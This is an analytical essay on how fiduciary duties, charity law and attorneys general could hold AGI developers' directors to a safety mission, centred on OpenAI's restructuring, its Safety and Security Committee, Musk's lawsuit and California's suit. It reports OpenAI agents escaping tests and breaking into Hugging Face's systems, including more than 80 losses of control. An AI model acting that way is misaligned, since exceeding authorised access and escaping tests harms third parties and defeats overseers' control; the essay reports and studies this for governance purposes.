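Directors chosen through a founder's special shares still owe fiduciary duties to the company. A charter for an AGI project could go further and require its directors to serve humanity or the governments behind the project. The effect of such a clause would depend on who could sue a director and what they would have to prove.

### Care, loyalty and monitoring

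The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation, even when that conflicts with their own interests or those of whoever appointed them. Company directors owe both duties to the company and its shareholders, while charity directors owe them in service of the charity's purpose.

Courts leave most decisions to directors. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake. The judge considers whether the decision was wise only if the plaintiff disproves one of these points. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The legislature then let companies exempt directors from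 paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies did so. Shareholders who want damages must now usually prove disloyalty or bad faith.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for finding out whether the company is obeying the law. They breach this duty if they don't try, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Delaware courts treat either breach as disloyalty, so the exemption for carelessness doesn't cover it.

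Before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), plaintiffs rarely got far with claims that directors had failed to monitor a company's risks. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers did not tell the board about repeated positive tests for listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because a board must make its own effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. Boeing's shareholders relied on this decision two years later.

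Safety would be just as central to an AGI developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The campaign found no public information on whether the board's safety committee had heard about this or earlier failures. Directors could defend themselves by showing that a warning never reached them, but only if they had set up a serious reporting system.

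The duty to monitor mainly requires directors to see that the company obeys the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that the bank's directors should have noticed its exposure to bad mortgages, because taking business risks is part of a director's job. If no law prohibited a dangerous training run, a court might treat the danger as another business risk. Binding safety rules would therefore strengthen the directors' duties as well as regulate the company directly.

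### Delaware's rules on balancing interests

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' interests, those of other affected people and a stated public benefit, but doesn't rank them. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A company could therefore adopt the good of humanity as its purpose without giving any human being a claim against its directors.

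Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance interests. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, so 2 per cent would have cost about $17 billion. If OpenAI listed at that valuation, the threshold would be $2 million, or about 0.0002 per cent of the company, which a group of campaigners might be able to afford. Bostrom writes that foreign governments could sue AGI Corp for neglecting its mission if it were a public benefit corporation, but under this rule they would have to own enough shares.

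They would also struggle to win. When a decision involves the balance, directors satisfy their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Court of Chancery first applied these rules in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that a private company needed money, and a committee of independent directors negotiated convertible debt with two existing investors. Conversion would raise their combined stake from about 25 to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders complained that the committee hadn't properly checked whether the market would offer better terms.

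In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, where Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The judge in *Drakes Landing* ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they must weigh other interests as well as price. He dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had complained mainly about price and had not challenged how the directors balanced all these interests together.

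The law firm Fenwick explains the ruling through Delaware's distinction between a standard of conduct (what directors should do) and a standard of review (how a court tests whether they did it). The judge left open whether a sale of control might require closer review. For most other decisions, the test is easy to pass. If directors had no conflict of interest, failing to balance the required interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise, so they are unlikely to pay damages.

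These rules protect a cautious board from its investors. If directors delay a profitable model because its test results worry them, shareholders who sue them are unlikely to win. But directors who release the model early have the same protection, provided they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

### Testing OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) doubts that so broad a duty could bind anyone. Humanity includes people whose disease AGI might cure next year and people who might die if the project moved too fast, so almost any decision would serve some beneficiaries.

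Charity law offers a partial answer, because a charity's directors serve a purpose and don't have to satisfy everyone who might benefit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI recognises that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". This is close to a legal duty to humanity, but the memorandum refers back to existing Delaware law and gives the beneficiaries no right to sue.

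The public generally has to rely on state attorneys general to enforce a charity's purpose. Musk sued OpenAI as a co-founder, but the court dismissed his claims because he had waited too long, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

Anyone who could sue would have to identify a breach. The Charter's most specific promise is to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. OpenAI suggested that this might apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge both the project's values and its chances, so a court would struggle to decide when the promise applied.

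OpenAI's 2025 restructuring produced a firmer rule. Not For Private Gain had warned that directors of the new public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. On safety and security issues, the final certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who approved a release to raise the share price would break this rule, although her motive might be hard to prove.

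The rule doesn't require directors to put safety first. A director could approve a risky model because she sincerely believed people needed the benefits of AGI soon, and her decision would be consistent with the mission. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues. A Pentagon contract might or might not be one. Most directors also sit on both the company's board and the nonprofit's, so they have to remember which duties apply to each vote. The California agreement requires annual training on this.

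Damages would be a poor remedy for any breach. Directors would normally pay them to the company, so the money would help its shareholders more than the people its AI had harmed, and no director could compensate humanity for a catastrophe. A court order blocking a release until the directors had followed the rules would be more useful.

OpenAI has more recently put less weight on the phrase. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company without mentioning a fiduciary duty, though the Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later. Delaware's attorney general made use of the Charter's principles one of the conditions for the restructuring (Delaware News, 2025), so OpenAI would risk a dispute if it abandoned them. By itself, the promise to humanity is an aspiration that an ordinary member of the public could not enforce.

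### Humanity as a beneficiary

The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent give the fullest argument for fiduciary duties to humanity in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). In their view, a fiduciary relationship arises when one party has discretionary power over the important interests of others who cannot protect themselves from it. Parents have such power over children, and states have it over everyone in their territory. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that nobody has a natural right to rule other people, so a state's power is legitimate only if it holds that power on behalf of the people it rules. They also argue that states share responsibility for humanity as a whole, because international law lets each state exclude outsiders from part of the earth.

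Their book is about states, but the argument applies naturally to a sole developer of AGI. Its directors would have power over people who had never agreed to it and could not turn to another developer. If this kind of power creates a duty, the directors would have one whether or not the charter mentioned it.

Even if there is a moral case for giving directors a legal duty to humanity, the law would still have to define that duty. Paul Miller and Andrew Gold's *Fiduciary Governance* (2015) argues that fiduciaries can serve abstract purposes as well as particular people, as charity trustees already do. Seth Davis's *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014) argues that loyalty works as a legal standard when beneficiaries have a reasonably clear common interest, but that citizens disagree about what their government should do. Humanity as a whole disagrees even more, though nearly everyone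 has an interest in avoiding extinction or permanent subjugation. Davis's objection is therefore weaker against a duty to prevent those outcomes than against a duty to maximise everyone's benefit.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue that directors with duties to many groups become answerable to none. Directors can defend almost any decision by pointing to a group that benefits, which makes it harder for shareholders to discipline them. The other groups gain little, because they still can't elect or dismiss directors. With Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined about a hundred takeovers by private equity firms in US states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders and often benefits for managers, but very little for anybody else.

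Other countries' laws raise the same problem. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several versions of the duty to act in a company's best interests, including those of the UK, Canada, New Zealand and India. Some versions let directors consider employees whom AI might replace, but those employees have extremely limited ability to enforce the duty.

Defenders of a duty to humanity can reply that accountability to shareholders is valuable only if shareholders want the right things, and that most of the harm from an AGI disaster would fall on other people. A charter could make the duty much less vague by ranking directors' obligations, and it could give someone other than shareholders the right to sue. These replies are persuasive only if the charter does both. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection still applies fully to a clause that only requires directors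 to consider everyone.

### Directors chosen by governments

An international project would answer to more clearly defined parties, its member governments. The best-known examples are the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty. Member governments choose the executive directors of both. At the World Bank, the largest shareholders appoint one each, while the other countries elect theirs in groups. Each institution pays its directors, who run it collectively and count as its officials.

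The executive directors are therefore supposed to represent governments and serve the institution at the same time. Joseph Gold, the IMF's longtime general counsel, argued that they are more than delegates, because a director's vote is valid even if it contradicts her government's instructions. Governments do still give instructions, and the US Congress has passed laws directing the Treasury to tell American directors how to vote, for example on loans to governments that seriously violate human rights.

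Under both institutions' founding treaties, the chief executive and staff owe their duty entirely to the institution, and member governments must not try to influence them in their work. The treaties contain no such rule for executive directors. The directors gave governments a say in how the institutions used their money, and governments probably wouldn't have provided it otherwise.

Company law is stricter about double roles. A director nominated by one shareholder owes the same duties as every other director, and the Delaware Supreme Court has held that serving two organisations does not weaken these duties. In the UK, directors must exercise independent judgement, so they may listen to the shareholder who nominated them but can't simply follow its instructions.

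New Zealand makes an exception that could suit a company owned by several governments. If shareholders set up a company for a joint venture, its constitution may expressly let a director act in the interests of one shareholder, even against the company's interests. The exception openly permits what nominees often do already. In an AGI project, though, it would also mean that no director had to put the project's purpose first.

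### A director told to approve an unsafe training run

Suppose a government has chosen one of the project's directors. The risk team estimates a 3 per cent chance that the next training run will produce a model the project can't control. The director thinks any chance above 1 per cent is unacceptable. The government is worried that a rival state will start its own project, and tells her to vote for the run.

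| Legal regime | What the director must do | Who could challenge her vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | Vote for what she believes is best for the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Balance profit, affected people and the stated purpose | Shareholders with 2 per cent, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed |
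| The same, with OpenAI's rule on safety | Consider only the mission | Shareholders; possibly an attorney general, if a similar agreement existed |
| Charity | Further the charity's purpose | Usually the attorney general or a fellow director |
| New Zealand joint venture company | Follow her government if she chooses and the constitution allows it | Shareholders, if she went beyond that permission |
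| International body on the IMF's model | Serve the institution, with no express ban on instructions | Other governments, through the institution's own procedures |

In any of these organisations, the director could ask her government for the reasons behind an instruction, since the instruction alone gives her nothing to weigh. The government might know something about the rival that changes her estimate of the danger, and a careful director would take that into account.

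If she votes for the run in an ordinary company while believing that it will harm the company, she is acting in bad faith, and the business judgment rule won't protect her. Messages in which she told her government that the run was unsafe would be strong evidence against her. In a public benefit corporation, a court could also find that she wasn't disinterested, especially if her government would decide her next job. It is less clear who could enforce a rule like OpenAI's. The 2 per cent threshold applies to lawsuits about balancing, so it might not cover lawsuits over a rule that forbids directors to balance.

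A lawsuit might still achieve little. If the run went well, the company would have no loss to recover, and if it went disastrously, a judgment would come too late. To prevent the harm, shareholders would need to learn of the instruction and get a court order before the run began.

At an institution like the IMF, the director's vote would count however she cast it. If she represented a group of countries that disagreed, she would have to cast all their votes the same way. She would be immune from lawsuits over her official acts unless the institution waived immunity. A government that thought she had violated the treaty could ask for an interpretation, but the executive directors themselves would decide first, and the government could then appeal to the governors, whom the member states appoint.

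People outside the institution would have even less chance. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian villagers sued the corporation, the World Bank arm that lends to private companies, over damage from a coal-fired power plant it had financed. The US Supreme Court ruled that the corporation did not have absolute immunity. But lower courts later dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had taken place mainly in India.

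She could vote no under all of these regimes, except perhaps in a joint venture whose constitution required her to obey her government rather than just permitting it. Her government would have little basis for suing her, but it might not need to. At the World Bank, a government that appoints its own director can replace her at any time, while a director elected by a group of countries serves a two-year term that the treaty gives them no way to cut short. A director with a fixed term could refuse an instruction and keep her seat for the next vote, whereas resigning in protest would let her government send someone more obedient.

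### Drafting a duty that someone could enforce

A charter for an AGI project should name a purpose narrow enough for a court to apply. Directors might have to prevent the project from losing control of its models and prevent any person or government from using them to seize power illegally. Judges would find it much easier to ask whether directors had obtained evidence on these two dangers than to ask whether they had benefited humanity.

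The charter also needs an order of priority. It could let directors weigh profit, national advantage and the benefits of faster progress only when choosing among plans that meet a stated safety limit. For votes on that limit, the treaty could extend the IMF's staff rule to directors, with governments promising not to instruct them. Delaware's public benefit law permits a company's certificate to treat failure to follow this order of priority as disloyalty.

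If directors owe such a duty, someone must be able to sue to enforce it. Shareholders might want the risky decision, and a government that had given an improper instruction would be unlikely to complain about it. The charter could give the right to sue to any two directors, any founding government, and an independent office with its own budget and access to secret documents. An international body would also need a tribunal and a limited waiver of its immunity. The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a modest precedent. Since 1993 it has investigated complaints from people affected by the bank's projects, but it reports to the bank's executive directors and cannot overrule them.

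These parties would need evidence, so directors should have to give written reasons before an approved run starts. In *Drakes Landing*, the judge repeatedly noted that the plaintiffs had not obtained company records before suing, according to the law firm Akerman. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, advises directors of public benefit corporations to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests. A public benefit corporation has to report on its purpose only once every two years, and only to shareholders. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) notes that the law requires no independent audit.

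The reasons should include the risk estimate, the evidence for it, any disagreement among the experts and any contact with a government about the vote. A tribunal could check whether the directors had considered the required evidence in the required order, without deciding for itself how dangerous the model was. If they hadn't, it could send the decision back and keep the run on hold.

This procedure would have drawbacks. Lawyers might reduce the reasons to standard phrases, and much of the evidence would be too sensitive to publish. A government could also sue just to delay a run it disliked. A deadline of perhaps two weeks for the tribunal's first ruling would limit the delay, though project leaders who believed they were in a race might resent even that.

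## Can attorneys general and courts hold a company to a charitable mission?

A charter could name people who may sue an AGI project's directors for neglecting its purpose. In every US state, the attorney general or a similar official can already go to court to make a charity pursue its stated purpose, and the charity's directors cannot choose or dismiss that official. In 2024 and 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power to win concessions from OpenAI, which had planned to remove its business from its nonprofit's control.

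### Why the attorney general enforces a charity's purpose

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their interests, but a charity has no shareholders. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too hard to identify to have rights of their own, and if everyone who might benefit could sue, a charitable hospital might spend much of its income on lawyers. The law therefore relies mainly on the state attorney general to hold a charity to its mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general represents all of humanity when she supervises it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware has authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there.

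In California, the few other people who may sue include the charity's directors and officers, any members it has, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. Donors usually can't sue merely because they gave money, though a donor who attached a specific purpose to a gift may be able to enforce it.

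A court that finds a breach can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. It can also remove directors, make them repay what the charity lost, or transfer the assets to another charity. Attorneys general often get much of what they want without a trial, because a charity that is about to sell or reorganise its business needs to avoid years of uncertainty. An attorney general can promise not to object if the charity accepts their conditions.

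### Hershey and the health insurers

The Hershey Trust holds the controlling shares of the Hershey chocolate company for the benefit of a school for poor children in Pennsylvania. In 2002 it had about 31 per cent of the equity and 77 per cent of the votes. Staff of the state's attorney general had encouraged the trustees to diversify, and the trustees decided to sell because more than half of the trust's wealth was in the company. Employees and townspeople protested, because a buyer might close the local factories. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. In early September the judge barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale without the court's permission. Two weeks later they voted 10 to 7 to turn down $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

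The dispute ended less than two months after the first news of the sale, so an attorney general can act quickly when there is a single transaction to stop. It is less clear that Fisher served the charity. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) estimates that abandoning the sale lost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The school lost money so that the town could keep its employer. Fisher's defenders could argue that Milton Hershey built the town as well as the school and would have wanted both to survive. But an official who enforces a charity's purpose has some freedom to reinterpret it, and a mission to benefit all of humanity leaves much more room for this than a mission to run a school.

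In the 1990s, many nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. They had built their businesses as charities, often without paying tax, so regulators insisted that the value of those businesses stay with charity. When the California insurer Health Net converted in 1992, about $300 million went to the new California Wellness Foundation. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the Wellness Foundation's chief executive, Richard Tate, credits the attorneys general of the time, although the state's corporations regulator did much of the negotiating.

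Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it to the public in 1993. Blue Cross argued at first that it owed the public no endowment because it was still a nonprofit. After three years of pressure from regulators, legislators and consumer groups, two new foundations received more than $3 billion.

These settlements preserved the charitable money but gave up control of the insurers. The new foundations could pay for clinics and research, but they had no say in how the insurers treated patients. This was tolerable in health care, where grants can buy much of what the charities once provided. A foundation that had lost control of an AI developer could not buy the safety of the developer's models in the same way. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies nevertheless asked California to follow this precedent and move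 OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Their request would make sense to someone who thought OpenAI's nonprofit had already lost control in practice.

### OpenAI's plan of 2024 and its reversal

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, on terms that let them ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review the same month. In December OpenAI published a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

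Charity law reaches a company only through the nonprofit that controls it. Under OpenAI's proposed restructuring, the nonprofit would no longer have controlled the company, so the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their power over the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, pointed this out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Other opponents had commercial motives. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the conversion. Elon Musk was already trying to stop it in court.

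OpenAI reversed its position on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributed the change to pressure from her and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussions with the two states. Since both sides give much the same account, the attorneys general probably caused the reversal. Musk's offer that February to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.4 billion may also have contributed, because it gave directors who wanted to keep him out their own reason to leave special voting rights with the nonprofit.

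### The agreements of October 2025

California signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. OpenAI immediately completed the restructuring, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

| Matter | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's role | Grants and charitable programmes | Control of the company's board and oversight of safety |
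| Its stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Who appoints the company's directors | Shareholders | The Foundation alone |
| Who can remove them | Shareholders | The Foundation, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes |
| Who can stop an unsafe release | The company | The company, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
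| Notice to the states | No special duty | 21 days before major changes (California); advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware) |

Shareholders may remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders hold 74 per cent of the votes, so removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take

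66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 90 per cent

of them. New share issues would make it easier. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15 per cent, about 78 per cent of the others would be enough.

The right to more shares is a warrant that pays out only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so a tenfold rise would mean about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this potential payout could tempt the Foundation to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

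The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares. It keeps that control only while it holds the shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period starts only once the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review them.

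Bonta has a right to notice of proposed changes, which is weaker than a veto. If he disliked a change, he would have about three weeks to study it and ask a judge for an injunction. The memorandum also requires senior people from the company to be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year.

The same people largely run both organisations. The Foundation had a year to ensure that two of its directors did not also sit on the company's board. The first was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The Foundation's other nine directors serve on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published on the first anniversary of the agreements.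 If those nine think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to dismiss them is of little use, because they would have to vote to dismiss themselves.

The company's directors also decide which of them count as independent. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives the example of a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreements. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, an outside director in 2023, all had personal stakes in Cerebras. An attorney general would have good reason to ask who negotiated the price, though the stakes don't prove that anyone acted improperly.

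### Has the safety committee used its power?

The Safety and Security Committee had four members when Fortune (2025) published an interview with Kolter shortly after the restructuring. It can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee, in effect, a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

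Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" at the time, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence has appeared since. Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review (reported by Not For Private Gain). The two formal requests show that the committee does more than give routine approval, but outsiders cannot judge how independent it was without knowing how long the delays were or whether management also wanted them.

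The committee's part in the pauses later that year is harder to establish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight. In August OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents this as the company's own decision, as does Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company said it had also chosen not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have asked for one or both of these steps, approved them, or only heard about them.

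The committee's clearest power is to stop releases, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. The committee may also oversee development and require safeguards, but it can't object to a dangerous test it doesn't know about, and its members are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. The *OpenAI Report Card* contends that the 2025 agreement obliges the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, but California's memorandum contains no such clause. That was a serious omission, and a future attorney general could ask for such a clause the next time OpenAI needs the state's cooperation.

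### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued in federal court. He accused Altman and Brockman of collecting donations for a charity and then, with Microsoft's help, using it to build a business that enriched them. His claims included breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In January 2026 his lawyers estimated the defendants' wrongful gains at up to $134 billion.

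A donor with no continuing role in a charity needs some basis to enforce its purpose, so Musk could not win only by showing that OpenAI had become more commercial. He argued that he had given the money on specific conditions, including that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that he had set no such conditions, had himself favoured a for-profit company when he expected to run it, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own AI business.

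In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, though she offered to hold the trial early. OpenAI completed the restructuring about six months before the jury heard the case. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, but she accepted it and dismissed his claims.

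Nobody therefore decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or what the remedy should have been. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could reach those questions. The verdict doesn't prevent California from raising them, because the state gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, much longer than a private plaintiff usually has, and Bonta was not a party to Musk's case. He agreed not to object to the restructuring, which would make challenging it now awkward, but only on condition that OpenAI had told him everything material.

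The trial made a lot of evidence public, including Kolter's testimony about the committee and details of executives' investments in OpenAI's suppliers. In May, a coalition of charities wrote to ask Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to check whether its board was independent enough before the company listed its shares. The coalition's announcement, published by the Economic Security Project, cited evidence from the lawsuit. Even if he loses, a wealthy private plaintiff with a grudge can uncover facts that an attorney general's staff might not have found.

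### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents escaped from tests. He named the Foundation and the company as defendants. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, though eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

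The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law. Neither is for a breach of charity law or of the 2025 agreement. In the first, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let the models enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the second, he argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs a community, because its possible harm outweighs its social value.

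Bonta could have made the same claims against a developer with no charitable mission. They probably suited him better than charity law claims because they target the company directly. To win under charity law, he would have had to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, for example by ignoring warnings, and judges usually defer to directors who took some care. In a nuisance case, he can focus on what the company did without proving what each director knew. The 2025 memorandum does not prevent such a case, because the parties agreed that it would not affect their rights in other litigation.

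He wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits it earned unlawfully. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to

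80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. They could be far larger if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to use its regular meetings with his office to provide timely information about its operations. If the allegation is true, those meetings didn't give him the information he needed about the most serious incidents.

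OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed similar breaches, which gives some support to the point about other laboratories, but that point is a weak defence to a nuisance claim. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. The case had then been open for less than a week, and no judge had ruled on either claim.

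### Staff, politics and time

Most states have very few people to supervise charities. A 2016 survey by Cindy Lott and colleagues, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted the equivalent of about 350 full-time staff across the country. The US has more than a million charities, so there was roughly one person for every 3,000. Delaware had to hire outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review OpenAI's plan, and the review took more than a year. California can charge OpenAI for experts only when reviewing a transaction that requires 21 days' notice. To check the safety committee's judgement about a new model, the state would have to find and pay for different specialists itself.

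Attorneys general are also politicians. Voters elect them in most states, including California and Delaware, and many go on to run for governor. Letitia James called the National Rifle Association a terrorist organisation while campaigning to become New York's attorney general in 2018, and sued the gun-rights group over its executives' spending two years later. A jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misused its money, so the case had merit. But her remark let the group's supporters dismiss the lawsuit as a vendetta, and a developer sued by an ambitious attorney general could make the same claim.

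Economic pressure can also discourage enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted about $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. When Bonta announced the 2025 agreement, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Keeping the headquarters there helps preserve his jurisdiction, but it also brings jobs and tax revenue, which have nothing to do with whether a charity is pursuing its mission. These economic benefits did not stop him from suing OpenAI a year later.

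Courts are slow unless there is a transaction to block. Hershey's trustees gave up their planned sale within weeks because they couldn't sell without the judge's permission. James's case against the National Rifle Association took three and a half years to reach a verdict, and LaPierre resigned only as the trial was about to begin. A dangerous training run is more like the NRA case, because the company needs nobody's permission to start it. An attorney general, like a shareholder, would have to learn about the run in time to ask for an emergency order. If the run took three months, it would end while the parties to an ordinary lawsuit were still exchanging documents.

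A federal AGI project would escape this kind of enforcement, because an agency isn't a charity and the Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations without the consent of Congress. The nearest federal equivalents are inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. They can report misconduct to Congress but can't sue to stop it, and the president can remove them, as Donald Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. If a private developer did secret work for the government, a state could still supervise the developer's nonprofit, but federal officials could keep the evidence classified, and Congress could override the state's powers by law.

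National courts normally can't hear cases against an international project, so an independent office created by the project's treaty would have to do the attorney general's job. The hardest part would be choosing who runs it. If the same governments appointed both the board and the enforcer, a government that wanted a risky training run to go ahead could put pressure on both.

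## Does it help to let an independent trust choose the board?

Boards tend to defer to whoever chooses their members, whether that is a chief executive, a founder or a group of governments. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees own no part of the company. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offering price that valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

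### How the trust works

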